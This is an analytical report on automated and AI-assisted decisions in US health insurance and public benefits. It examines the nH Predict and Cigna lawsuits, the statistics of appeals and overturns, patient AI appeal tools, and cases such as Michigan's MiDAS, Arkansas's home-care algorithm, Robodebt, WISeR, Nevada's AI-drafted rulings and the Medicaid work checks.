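
### The alleged 90% error rate

The lawsuit is best known for alleging that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. According to BenefitsPRO (2023), the complaint inferred this rate from the share of denials that administrative law judges reverse on appeal, which it put at about 90%. That share is a reversal rate for appealed denials, not an error rate for the algorithm, but Humanoid Liability's *ai healthcare claim denial litigation*, an unsigned web page, calls error rates above 90% "documented."

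Very few patients get that far. An overturn rate covers only the denials that people appealed, so it can't give the error rate for all denials unless the appealed ones are typical. The overall rate is:

error rate = (a × r) + ((1 − a) × u)

Here *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* is the share of appealed denials that reviewers overturn, and *u* is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The formula assumes that reviewers are always right. Even under that assumption, *u* is unknown because nobody reviewed the unappealed denials.

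According to Potter, all Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. If the rates were exactly 12% and 80%, patients appealed 384,000 denials, won 307,200 of those appeals, and left about 2.8 million denials unchallenged.

The appeal figures don't show how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong, so they fit a wide range of error rates equally well. If none were wrong, the error rate was 307,200 out of 3.2 million, or 9.6%. It was 18.4% if one in ten was wrong, 53.6% if half were, and 97.6% if all were.

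The complaint's own numbers narrow the error rate even less. *UnitedHealth Group’s ‘Flawed’ AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage* reports that the complaint alleges only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The 0.2% is also so far below the 12% for Medicare Advantage that it probably covers a different group of patients or denials.

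Patients who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, or more help from their doctors, so the overturn rate may exaggerate the error rate. But some of the sickest patients may have excellent cases and be too ill to appeal, which would make the overturn rate understate it. Determining which effect is larger would require data on the unappealed cases.

A reversal also doesn't always mean the denial was a mistake. The reviewer may have seen records the insurer never received. If UnitedHealth pays late-stage appeals to avoid a ruling, as the plaintiffs allege, some reversals reflect its legal strategy, and the plaintiffs can hardly count each of those payments as proof of an error.

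These figures also don't isolate nH Predict. UnitedHealth says the complaint's overturn figure appears to come from the whole Medicare Advantage market, which includes insurers and treatments unconnected to the tool. Measuring the tool's accuracy would require comparing its forecasts with the care patients turned out to need, including patients whose stays the insurer approved in full.

The error rate for denials is not hard to measure with access to the files. Independent clinicians could review a random sample of all denials, appealed or not, against the full medical records. A sample of 400 would give the rate to within about 5 percentage points. UnitedHealth has offered the plaintiffs a sample of class members' records, which might be enough for such a review if the records are chosen at random. To learn whether nH Predict raised the error rate, the clinicians would also need a comparable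 sample of denials made without it.

### Cigna and Humana

Cigna's PxDx does a different job. It works at the matching stage, where software checks the codes on a claim against the insurer's rules. According to Potter's summary of the complaint against Cigna, PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. A doctor working at that speed could not have read any of the patients' records. Cigna has replied that PxDx is sorting software, not AI, according to Humanoid Liability.

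Whether someone needs to review a patient's case depends more on the reason for the denial than on what Cigna calls its software. If a plan doesn't cover a test for a given diagnosis, having a doctor read the whole record might add little. But if the insurer denies the test as not medically necessary for this patient, someone has to look at the patient's case, however simple the software is.

The two tools also raise different doubts about human review. Doctors at Cigna allegedly approved the software's results without looking, while doctors and coordinators at UnitedHealth allegedly had time to look but were under pressure to agree with the forecast. Requiring a physician to sign every denial would not solve either problem.

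In March 2025, a federal court in California allowed at least part of the Cigna case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, to proceed. Potter listed it among the suits still being fought in September 2026.

The case against Humana also concerns nH Predict, because naviHealth worked for Humana too. The *Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), filed in Kentucky, accuses the company of "illegal and undisclosed deployment" of AI in place of doctors. Humanoid Liability reports that a ruling in August 2025 let the class action proceed. Evidence from the Minnesota case may help the Humana plaintiffs, but they would still have to show how Humana's own staff used the forecasts.

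### What is proved and what is disputed

No court has found that any of the three insurers let software decide claims. UnitedHealth has confirmed that nH Predict forecasts the length of nursing-home stays and that coordinators use the forecasts to plan discharges and help schedule reviews. It disputes that the tool determines coverage, that staff had to follow it, and that the company repeats denials to wear patients down.

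Elkins cited a US Senate investigation from October 2024 as confirming that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is good evidence that something changed, but naviHealth's staff and review procedures came with its software, so the increase doesn't measure how much the forecasts contributed. The Senate figure also covers several kinds of care, and UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only for nursing homes.

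None of the three lawsuits is about a language model. nH Predict is a predictive tool, and PxDx, on Cigna's account, only sorts claims.

### How much AI insurers use, and the case for it

The 2024 survey figures that Mello and colleagues cite on large insurers' use of AI cover different kinds of software. They don't show at which of the five points insurers use the software, or how many patients it affects. A count of insurers can also obscure how many rely on the same vendor. naviHealth reviews care for UnitedHealthcare and for other companies' Medicare Advantage plans, so a flaw in nH Predict could affect the members of several insurers.

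There is even less evidence on language models. Some of the products that Mello and colleagues examined can show a language model's text to the reviewer and send it to the patient. Little is known about how many insurers use such products or how often reviewers change the text. A language model's summary may be harder to check than a forecast. A reviewer can see that a forecast of 16 days is too short for a patient who can't stand, but can't tell from a fluent summary what it has left out.

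The number of requests is one reason to automate prior authorization. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023, according to Potter, denying 3.2 million requests and approving about 94%. Software that immediately approved straightforward requests would spare millions of patients a wait and give nurses and doctors more time for difficult cases.

Automation could also prevent some mistakes. Human reviewers get tired, overlook pages and apply the same criteria differently. Software can apply a rule the same way every time and prompt for a missing document before anyone denies the request. A correction at intake might have helped Mathew Evins, whose back surgery was approved only after a company found a coding error in his records.

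UnitedHealth also cites cost and planning. Congress designed Medicare Advantage partly to control spending, and Medicare's regulators have described reviews of this kind as a way to "reduce inappropriate utilization." The company says an early forecast gives coordinators time to arrange home care or order safety equipment before the patient leaves. This is a reasonable use of a forecast, but the insurer could do it without also using the forecast to schedule coverage reviews.

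These benefits are plausible, but the court filings do not compare waiting times or mistakes before and after an insurer automated its reviews. If the rule is wrong, applying it consistently also harms more patients than a careless reviewer would, because the software repeats the error in every case the rule covers.

If software wrongly approves a nursing-home stay, the insurer pays for some extra days, but if it contributes to a wrongful denial, a patient may go home unable to walk. An insurer could therefore let software approve requests but never deny them, and still get most of the speed of automation. UnitedHealth says it has a similar rule for its care coordinators. Requests the software didn't approve would still need careful review, and doctors might come to see them as doubtful for that reason alone.

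## Measuring whether AI help changes insurance appeals

An AI tool can help patients file appeals they would not otherwise have filed, or make their appeals more likely to succeed. To measure either effect, researchers need to know how often patients appeal without the tool and how often those appeals succeed.

### How often patients appeal and win

The most complete public figures cover private plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace under the Affordable Care Act (ACA). According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of them, or 0.3%. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of appealed denials, but its own counts give 63%, so patients won 34% to 37% of the time. Very few of those who lost then appealed to an outside reviewer.

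Patients do better when they appeal a refusal of prior authorization. The table adds figures from two KFF publications, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The second covers the largest insurers in each market. Medicaid is the public program for people with low incomes.

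| Plans and year | What KFF counts | Denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ACA marketplace, 2024** | In-network claims after treatment | 19% | 0.3% | 34–37% |
| **ACA marketplace, 2025** | Standard prior authorization requests | 18% | Not published | 43% |
| **Medicare Advantage, 2024** | All prior authorization requests | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| **Medicare Advantage, 2025** | Standard prior authorization requests | 12% | Not published | 67% |
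| **Medicaid managed care, 2025** | Standard prior authorization requests | 14% | Not published | 47% |

KFF used different methods for the 2024 and 2025 rows, which may explain part of the apparent sharp increase in Medicare Advantage insurers' strictness. For 2024, it pooled all requests and counted partial reversals as overturned. For 2025, it weighted the results by enrollment, which gives more influence to UnitedHealth because it receives few requests per member, and UnitedHealth denies a high share of them.

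The largest gap in the data is employer insurance, which covers most people under 65. Many employers pay their workers' claims themselves, and no public data exist on prior authorization in those plans. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners reports that insurers in the individual and group markets denied 16% of claims in 2024, but it shares its full data only with state regulators.

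These figures show no sign of an AI-driven surge in appeals up to 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2019, 11.7% in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024. A later surge could be missing from the data because insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals for 2025.

### Why a survey finds that half of people appeal

The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, published in June 2026, reports a much higher appeal rate. The foundation surveyed 4,589 privately insured adults under 65. Of these, 21% said that they or a family member had been refused coverage in the past year for care a doctor recommended, and about half of that group appealed.

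The Commonwealth Fund's finding is compatible with KFF's appeal rate of 0.3%, because KFF counts claims and the Commonwealth Fund counts people. KFF's enrollment figures imply that roughly 15 million people had HealthCare.gov plans in 2025, so 85 million denied claims would be very roughly six per member. Most of those denials probably never become a dispute. Insurers gave administrative reasons, such as duplicate claims or missing information, for 25% of in-network denials, and cited medical necessity for only 5%.

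Suppose 100 people each have 20 claims denied in a year, and 50 of the people contest one claim each. Half the people have contested a denial, but they have contested only 2.5% of the denied claims (50 of 2,000). If only ten of them file a formal appeal, while the other 40 phone the insurer or ask the doctor to resubmit the claim, the official appeal rate is 0.5%.

The survey also includes prior authorization, which the claims data leave out. Its respondents may describe informal challenges as appeals. One man in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups, for example, planned to appeal by asking his physical therapist to reword and resubmit the request. If a claim is paid after resubmission, KFF doesn't count it as denied.

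Mistaking denied claims for people can produce impossible numbers. *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, by Rogin, Mufson and Immell, reported on PBS that about 73 million Americans on ACA plans had in-network claims denied in 2023. That is several times the number of people in the HealthCare.gov plans KFF studies, so the 73 million must be claims.

The survey gives designers of an appeal tool a better idea of who might use it. Many people who didn't appeal thought it would make no difference, doubted they had the right, or didn't know whom to contact. A chatbot can explain the right to appeal and find the address even if it adds nothing to the medical argument. *Are patients giving up on prior authorization denials they could win?* (Shryock, 2026) reports a survey in which most people who faced a delay or denial abandoned the care, while nearly half of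 those who appealed won. The potential benefit is large if these patients are typical.

### How patients' appeal tools work

Tools such as Counterforce Health's free assistant find the rule the insurer applied, look for evidence that the patient meets it, and draft a letter connecting the two. Counterforce is also developing a voice product to phone insurers for patients, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Power to the Patients*. Counterforce and Fight Health Insurance are among a small but growing number of companies that help patients with denials.

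Past decisions can be as useful as medical research. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that demands an X-ray before it will pay for an MRI. If a California regulator has overturned a denial based on the same demand, the tool can reuse the regulator's wording in the next patient's appeal. A patient working alone would probably not know about that decision. Knowledge of past decisions is part of the repeat player's expertise that Galanter thought one-shotters lacked.

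Claimable charges $50 per case. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports that the company restricts its model to a curated collection of medical studies, insurance law, earlier appeals and clinical policies to prevent invented citations. As a result, Claimable could automate appeals for only 28 conditions and 90 treatments. A general chatbot will attempt an appeal for any condition, but the patient has to supply the policy and check the citations.

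Sheer Health answers questions for free and charges patients who want it to handle a denied claim, according to Vollers's Stateline article on these tools. Its staff can phone the insurer or track down a missing record, help that a letter alone doesn't provide. All of these services depend on the documents they receive, so a patient's right to see the insurer's file affects how well the services work.

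### Success claims and independent tests

Claimable reports that about three in four users get their denials reversed. That is about twice the overturn rate for marketplace claims but lower than the 80.7% rate for Medicare Advantage prior authorization in 2024, so how good it is depends on which patients Claimable serves. Its users, who pay $50 and have one of the conditions it chose to cover, may also have stronger cases than average.

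The letter may not be the only reason an appeal succeeds. According to *3rd player enters the AI arms race between payers and health systems* (2026), Claimable sometimes sends its letters to executives, politicians and journalists as well as to the appeals department. An insurer might reverse a denial to avoid bad publicity, whatever the quality of the argument.

It is hard to tell from a single successful appeal whether AI help changed the outcome. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) retells Bloomberg's story of Amy Smith, a Kentucky teacher with a rare bile duct cancer whose insurer refused to cover a liver transplant. After repeated denials, she won approval with help from a company that uses AI to draft appeals, and she received the liver in May. The help may have been decisive, since her husband had thought there was nothing left to do. But her doctors at a leading cancer center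 had already found her eligible, and another appeal without AI might also have succeeded.

In an independent study, *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write letters for 45 invented cases. None of the three is a current leading model. The 135 letters were initial requests from doctors, not appeals. Each model averaged more than 97% of the available points for clinical accuracy, argument and presentation.

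The letters were much weaker on paperwork. None of GPT-4o's letters, and only about half of the other models' letters, included the billing codes that many insurers need to process a request. Only 12 of the 135 letters specified how long the authorization should last. These omissions could matter more than the prose. An executive at Duly Health and Care, an Illinois medical group, told Bloomberg that about 60% of the appeals the group won involved administrative problems such as missing records, according to Potter.

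Awan and Raza also withheld each insurer's approval criteria to see whether the models would anticipate them. In 16 cases the insurer required proof that other treatments had failed. Claude fully addressed that requirement in 15 letters, Gemini in 14, and GPT-4o in 8. A tool that looks up the patient's policy could supply the missing criteria, which is a good reason to expect a dedicated service to do better than a chatbot that has only the denial letter.

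Better letters don't necessarily win more appeals. Awan and Raza did not send their letters to insurers, and they acknowledge that high scores don't guarantee approval. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2026), reviewers likewise graded ChatGPT-5's letters on correctness and clinical reasoning. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), which assembles coverage rules for training and testing models, notes that some reviewers give letters minimal consideration. The paper presents this as reassurance that a poor letter does little harm, but it also means that improving a letter may not help much.

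### What a fair trial would compare

A fair trial would recruit people who had just received a denial and randomly assign each of them a plain leaflet explaining how to appeal, a general chatbot, or a dedicated tool. The leaflet matters because some of the benefit of AI may come simply from telling people they can appeal. Every appeal letter would go only to the appeals department, unless the trial tested publicity separately.

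The main result should be the share of people in each group whose care the insurer ends up covering, including people who never appeal. The overturn rate, which is the share of appeals that succeed, could be misleading on its own. Suppose that without AI, 100 people with strong cases appeal and 60 win. AI help leads another 100 people with weaker cases to appeal, and 30 of them win. The overturn rate falls from 60% to 45%, even though 30 more people have won.

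Such a trial wouldn't need to be very large. If 10% of the leaflet group appealed and half of them won, 5% of the group would get their denials reversed. If a tool doubled the number of appeals without changing the chance of winning, that share would rise to 10%. Detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance and 80% power would take about 430 people per group. The researchers should also record how long each decision took, since approval may come too late to help. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, nearly 80% of people who had received a decision on a prior authorization appeal had waited at least two weeks for it.

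### When an appeal is worth the trouble

In purely financial terms, a person should appeal when:

chance of success × value of the claim > cost of appealing

If a patient has a 40% chance of reversing a $2,000 denial, her appeal is worth $800 on average. If it takes 25 hours and she values her time at $40 an hour, it costs her $1,000, and she is better off giving up. A $50 tool that cuts the work to five hours lowers the cost to $250, so she should appeal, even though her chance of winning hasn't changed. With a $500 claim, the same appeal would be worth only $200, and the tool would not make it worthwhile.

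People decide whether to appeal based on the chance they think they have of winning. A patient who thinks she has a 10% chance values the $2,000 appeal at $200 and gives up even with the tool. Telling her the real overturn rate for her kind of plan could change her mind, even if the letter is no better. But many patients appeal to get treatment, not only money, and someone who needs a transplant won't give up because of this calculation.

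### What a wrongful denial is worth to the insurer

An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay keeps the money unless the patient appeals and wins. With *a* again as the appeal rate and *r* as the overturn rate, the amount it keeps is:

number of denials × value of each × (1 − a × r)

If insurers wrongly deny 1,000 claims worth $2,000 each, $2 million is at stake. The table shows what happens when the appeal rate rises from 1% to 10%.

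| Appealed denials overturned | Insurer pays if patients appeal 1% | Insurer pays if patients appeal 10% | Insurer still keeps at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40%** | $8,000 | $80,000 | $1,920,000 |
| **60%** | $12,000 | $120,000 | $1,880,000 |
| **80%** | $16,000 | $160,000 | $1,840,000 |
| **100%** | $20,000 | $200,000 | $1,800,000 |

At a 1% appeal rate, better appeal letters cost the insurer little. Doubling the overturn rate from 40% to 80% costs it another $8,000, while ten times as many appeals at the 40% rate cost it another $72,000. With those extra appeals, 40 patients get their money instead of four. But even if patients appealed 10% of the denials and won every time, the insurer would keep 90% of the money it denied.

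Reversals alone therefore give an insurer little financial reason to stop. It would need to face a further loss, such as a fine. With 10% of denials appealed and 80% of those overturned, a fine of $23,000 per reversal would cancel the gain from the other denials. At a 1% appeal rate, the fine would have to be $248,000. More appeals would make a realistic penalty much more effective.

The calculation shows that an insurer could leave a faulty rule or a badly calibrated algorithm in place for years without losing much money on appeals. It doesn't show that insurers deny claims deliberately. It also leaves out some costs to the insurer, including staff time on appeals, members who leave, and patients who become sicker and need more expensive care. When an employer pays its workers' claims itself, the savings go to the employer, not the insurer that runs the plan.

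Medicare Advantage data are consistent with this. Centene reversed 95.5% of its appealed denials in 2024 but still had the second-highest denial rate of the large insurers, 12.3%. Across all insurers, the denial rate was 7.4% in 2022 and 7.7% in 2024, even though the overturn rate stayed above 80% throughout. These figures make it hard to argue that losing appeals is enough to make insurers deny less, though they don't prove that the original denials were careless.

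### The arms race between insurers, doctors and patients

If AI makes appeals easier to write, insurers may use AI to answer them. A language model could summarize the patient's letter, compare it with the policy and draft a rejection within minutes. The patient would then have to appeal again, and extra appeals would put less pressure on the insurer because each took so little work to answer. The same software could also help patients by finding the insurer's obvious mistakes and reversing them the day the appeal arrived. Much depends on what happens after a rejection. In Medicare Advantage, a case automatically goes to an independent reviewer when the plan upholds its denial of prior authorization. Federal inspectors have suggested that this encourages plans to review appeals carefully, which may help explain why patients win more often in Medicare Advantage than in Medicaid or ACA plans.

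The number of appeals could itself become a problem. If patients with HealthCare.gov plans appealed 10% of their denied claims, insurers would receive about 8.5 million appeals a year instead of about 263,000. If each cost $100 to answer, the total would be $850 million, and insurers would probably pass much of that on in premiums. Many of those appeals would be pointless because the plan doesn't cover the service or the claim is a duplicate, so a good tool should tell patients when they have no case. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* also proposes models that predict which appeals deserve to succeed, so that regulators could deal with those cases sooner.

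Doctors' offices have their own reasons to automate. The physician-owned Iowa Clinic still has about 30 employees working on prior authorization, according to Potter. Awan and Raza estimate that AI drafts could save an average practice 7 to 14 physician hours a week. This is a projection, not a measured saving, and it assumes 43 requests a week, 20 to 30 minutes to write a letter, and 5 to 10 minutes to check a draft. If insurers respond to longer letters by demanding more documents, the practice may lose much of the time saved.

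It can be hard to tell who pays for such a contest, as a dispute over medical billing shows. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association blames AI billing tools for about $942 million in extra costs over two years. The association says that treatment did not increase to match, as it would have if patients were really sicker. If the association is right, insurers' members are paying for better paperwork. Companies that sell the tools reply that they are correcting years of incomplete records, which would mean insurers had been underpaying doctors. The figure covers billing, not appeals, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of patients' AI.

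The most certain way to reduce wrongful refusals of prior authorization is to stop requiring it where it serves little purpose. UnitedHealthcare says it is cutting its authorization volume by 30% from October 2026. Potter is skeptical of such announcements because insurers rarely disclose how often they used the requirements they are dropping. Massachusetts went further by making its insurers hand over detailed data for each type of service. It then banned prior authorization, and with it the need for appeal letters, for many in-network services, including some that insurers had nearly always approved, such as physical therapy and radiology for cancer patients.

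## Examining automated decisions about public benefits

A person who needs unemployment pay, food assistance or Medicaid usually has only one agency to apply to, while a patient who dislikes an insurer's decisions can sometimes switch plans. But constitutional and administrative law bind the agency and give claimants procedural rights that an insurer's customers may lack.

A wrongful decision can also do harm quickly. A family that loses food assistance may run short of food within days, and a disabled person who loses a home attendant may have nobody to help her out of bed the next morning. In several US programs, claimants who request a hearing before the cutoff date keep their benefits until the hearing officer decides, but those who don't see or understand the notice in time may miss that date. An agency that believes it has overpaid someone can often take the money from wages or tax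 refunds without suing first.

Michigan, Arkansas and Australia all automated decisions about public benefits in the 2010s, without using language models, and later had to undo them.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013, hoping to catch more fraud with fewer staff. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' and flagged mismatches as possible fraud. It created some mismatches itself because it sometimes spread wages evenly over a quarter. A worker who earned $6,000 in the six weeks before a layoff would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including weeks when the worker was on benefits.

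MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer checked. If no answer arrived within 10 days, the software could issue a finding of fraud without human involvement. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

Lawyers noticed the problem when many clients came to them with the same unexplained accusation of fraud. Claimants and their allies sued in federal court in 2015, and that year the agency stopped issuing fraud findings made by software alone. It later reviewed 62,784 findings and reversed 85% of the 40,195 made by the MiDAS software alone and 44% of the 22,589 that involved a person. The commonly quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review of the fully automated findings. In 2022, after the state's highest court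 allowed claimants to seek damages, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million.

These claimants mainly lacked an explanation of the findings against them, because the notices did not include which statement the agency considered false or how it had calculated the mismatch. A chatbot could have helped claimants answer the questionnaire, but only if they had seen it. The 44% is also a reason for caution about human review, since staff had taken part in thousands of findings that turned out to be wrong.

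### Arkansas's home-care hours

Arkansas's Medicaid program pays attendants to help disabled people bathe, eat and dress at home. Nurses used to set each person's weekly hours by their own judgment, which the state considered inconsistent. In 2016 it switched to an algorithm. A nurse still asked a long list of questions, but the software used some of the answers to sort people into about two dozen groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

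Nearly half of the roughly 8,000 people in the program lost hours, while many others gained some. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and her nurse could not tell her why.

Legal Aid of Arkansas received a rush of calls and sued. The state learned only during the litigation that its software vendor had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, a mistake that affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours of care. The lawyers also showed that small changes in a few answers could move someone into a group with far fewer hours. In 2018 a state judge struck down the system because the department had adopted it without properly notifying the public. The state replaced it with a different assessment the next year.

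Here, claimants could not redo the calculation because the notice gave the new number of hours but not the steps that led to it. Even an excellent language model could not have found the cerebral palsy error from that notice, because the error was in code that only the state and its vendor had.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, ran a scheme known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019, at full scale from 2016. It compared the income people had reported every two weeks with their yearly income in tax records. If they didn't explain a difference, Centrelink divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in every two-week period.

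Suppose someone earned A$2,000 every two weeks for half a year, lost the job, and received benefits for the other half. Their yearly income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 every two weeks. The calculation would show A$1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 two-week periods on benefits, even though the person had correctly reported earning nothing. Centrelink would then demand repayment.

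To dispute the debt, people needed old payslips, sometimes from employers that had closed. Centrelink staff had previously checked many discrepancies directly with employers. The scheme moved that work to people who had far less power to get the records.

Some people won on appeal in 2017, when a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not rely on them. Galanter's repeat players avoid unfavorable precedents in much the same way. The government did not concede that averaging was unlawful until November 2019, in a case that Victoria Legal Aid brought to the Federal Court for Deanna Amato. It then promised to refund about A$720 million on 470,000 debts. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had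 received legal advice against the method in 2014, before the scheme began.

A chatbot would have been most useful here, because anyone who understood the averaging could see the flaw, and a person with payslips could redo the calculation. But it would not have helped people recover lost records, and the method might have stayed in place even if hundreds of people had won their individual cases.

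### WISeR: paying contractors from Medicare's savings

Doctors in traditional Medicare don't need advance permission for most treatments. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which changed this for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and, in parts of the trial area, skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) explains that CMS hired six technology companies, one per state, and invited them to use AI. A human clinician must review every denial.

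In its request for applications, CMS cites an estimate that waste accounts for 25% of health care spending. In its official notice (CMS, 2025), it also cites an earlier requirement for prior authorization of repeated ambulance rides, which lowered spending with no sign of more emergencies, hospital stays or deaths. That is fairly good evidence that prior authorization can save money safely, but it doesn't show that private companies that use AI and have a financial interest in the result will do it equally well.

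WISeR contractors receive a share of the money Medicare doesn't spend. Hanson contrasts this with Medicare's regular claims contractors, which CMS reimburses for the cost of their reviews. According to the National Law Review, a WISeR contractor earns nothing on a refusal if the doctor gets a resubmitted request approved within 120 days, and it must return its payment if the doctor wins an appeal.

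That safeguard is weaker than it sounds. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that a doctor whose request fails can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim. She therefore has to risk not being paid. If she decides against the treatment, nobody can appeal and the contractor may keep its share. Resubmitting the request is safer, but the patient has to wait longer.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the program's secrecy, sued CMS for its records. It reports that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, which handles Washington, denied more requests than it approved. Contractors are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. Low scores for quality reduce a contractor's pay by only 5% to 10%.

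In Texas, contractors initially approved about 62% of requests, and approvals rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that contractors had not initially approved (22 of every 38). The figures don't show whether the remaining refusals were right.

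Many of the other early problems were administrative. CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and found that Arizona's contractor had sent none. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Ohio doctors nevertheless described patients in pain who waited weeks for an answer. If Innovaccer did as it said, those delays came from a broken approval process, not from AI determinations that the treatments were unnecessary.

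The contractors attributed much of the trouble to a rushed start, and some things have improved. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) says that from June it exempted doctors with approval rates of at least 80% for a year. Hanson notes that CMS's letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. But hospitals surveyed by the Washington State Hospital Association reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two.

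In June, House members asked CMS for data on WISeR, including its appeal and overturn rates, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026). Those rates would help show whether doctors can correct bad refusals. Congress may end the program before CMS provides the data. A House committee has approved a ban on funding it, and the temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on December 11.

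### Nevada's draft rulings

Nevada uses AI in unemployment benefit appeals, which are meant to catch the agency's mistakes. After a hearing, a Google system reviews the transcript and documents, checks the relevant law, and drafts a ruling. The ruling needs approval from a state official called an appeals referee.

Nevada had more than 10,000 unemployment appeals outstanding in 2024, about 1,500 of them left over from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The state could not easily hire more referees, whom the agency's chief information officer described in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) as "very specialized individuals who have knowledge of the law." The agency also expects the AI tool to make rulings more consistent.

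*Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's entry for a technology award, says the tool cut decision times by up to 75% and brought people their benefits sooner. Those claims are hard to accept because The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it in the coming weeks. By then the pandemic backlog had subsided. The 75% could describe how fast the tool prepared drafts in testing, but not how much sooner claimants got paid.

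The time savings in real use may also be modest. The tool can produce a ruling in about five minutes, and human review adds 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35. Without AI, a ruling takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours. The tool could save a lot of time on complicated cases and lose time on simple ones. But 30 minutes is least likely to be enough to check the draft against the record when the case is complicated.

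Accuracy was the main reason for the late start. In tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents. The agency says it has fixed these faults. The contract required at least 90% of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. At 90%, a backlog of 10,000 appeals would result in 1,000 wrong drafts, and claimants would depend on referees to notice them. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, considers the platform secure but worries that reviewers will trust it too much.

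The agency doesn't ask claimants for consent. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, says the tool is now in use and that people can't opt out. A claimant who doesn't know about the tool has no reason to check whether the ruling left out a document. If she does check, she can find such an omission without access to the software by comparing the ruling with the evidence she submitted, and an ordinary chatbot could help.

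### AI and the new Medicaid work checks

The largest new use of automation in US benefits will probably be in Medicaid. A 2025 law requires many adults aged 19 to 64 to show that they do 80 hours a month of work, community service or similar activity. CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that part-time study or earnings of $580 a month also count, and that the law exempts several groups, including caregivers of young children and people who are "medically frail." If a state can't verify that someone complies or is exempt, it must send a notice and allow 30 days for a reply before it can end their coverage.

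Tolbert, Diana and colleagues (2026) surveyed state officials early this year for *An Early Look at Policy Decisions*. Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma planned to use AI in the checks, and 21 states had not decided. Five of the six planned to use it to process documents and match data, three to deal directly with the public, and two to search medical claims for diagnoses that might make someone exempt. New Mexico's AI, for instance, will help verify pay stubs, volunteer timesheets and class schedules, according to *New Mexico one of handful of states using AI* in the Kiowa County Press.

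Officials have good reasons to want software to check enrollees' status. Officials in focus groups estimated that existing data could confirm the status of 60% to 80% of current enrollees subject to the rules. Caseworkers would have to handle the rest, and many states are short of staff. People whose status the software can confirm also avoid the paperwork.

Automating decisions about medical frailty is much riskier. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026) summarizes an article by Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy, who think AI is well suited to reading a pay stub but not to judging whether an illness significantly impairs someone's ability to work. They also point out that states must choose between a strict setting, which removes more people who qualify, and a lenient one, which keeps more people who don't and can lead to federal penalties.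 A claimant is unlikely to learn which setting the state chose.

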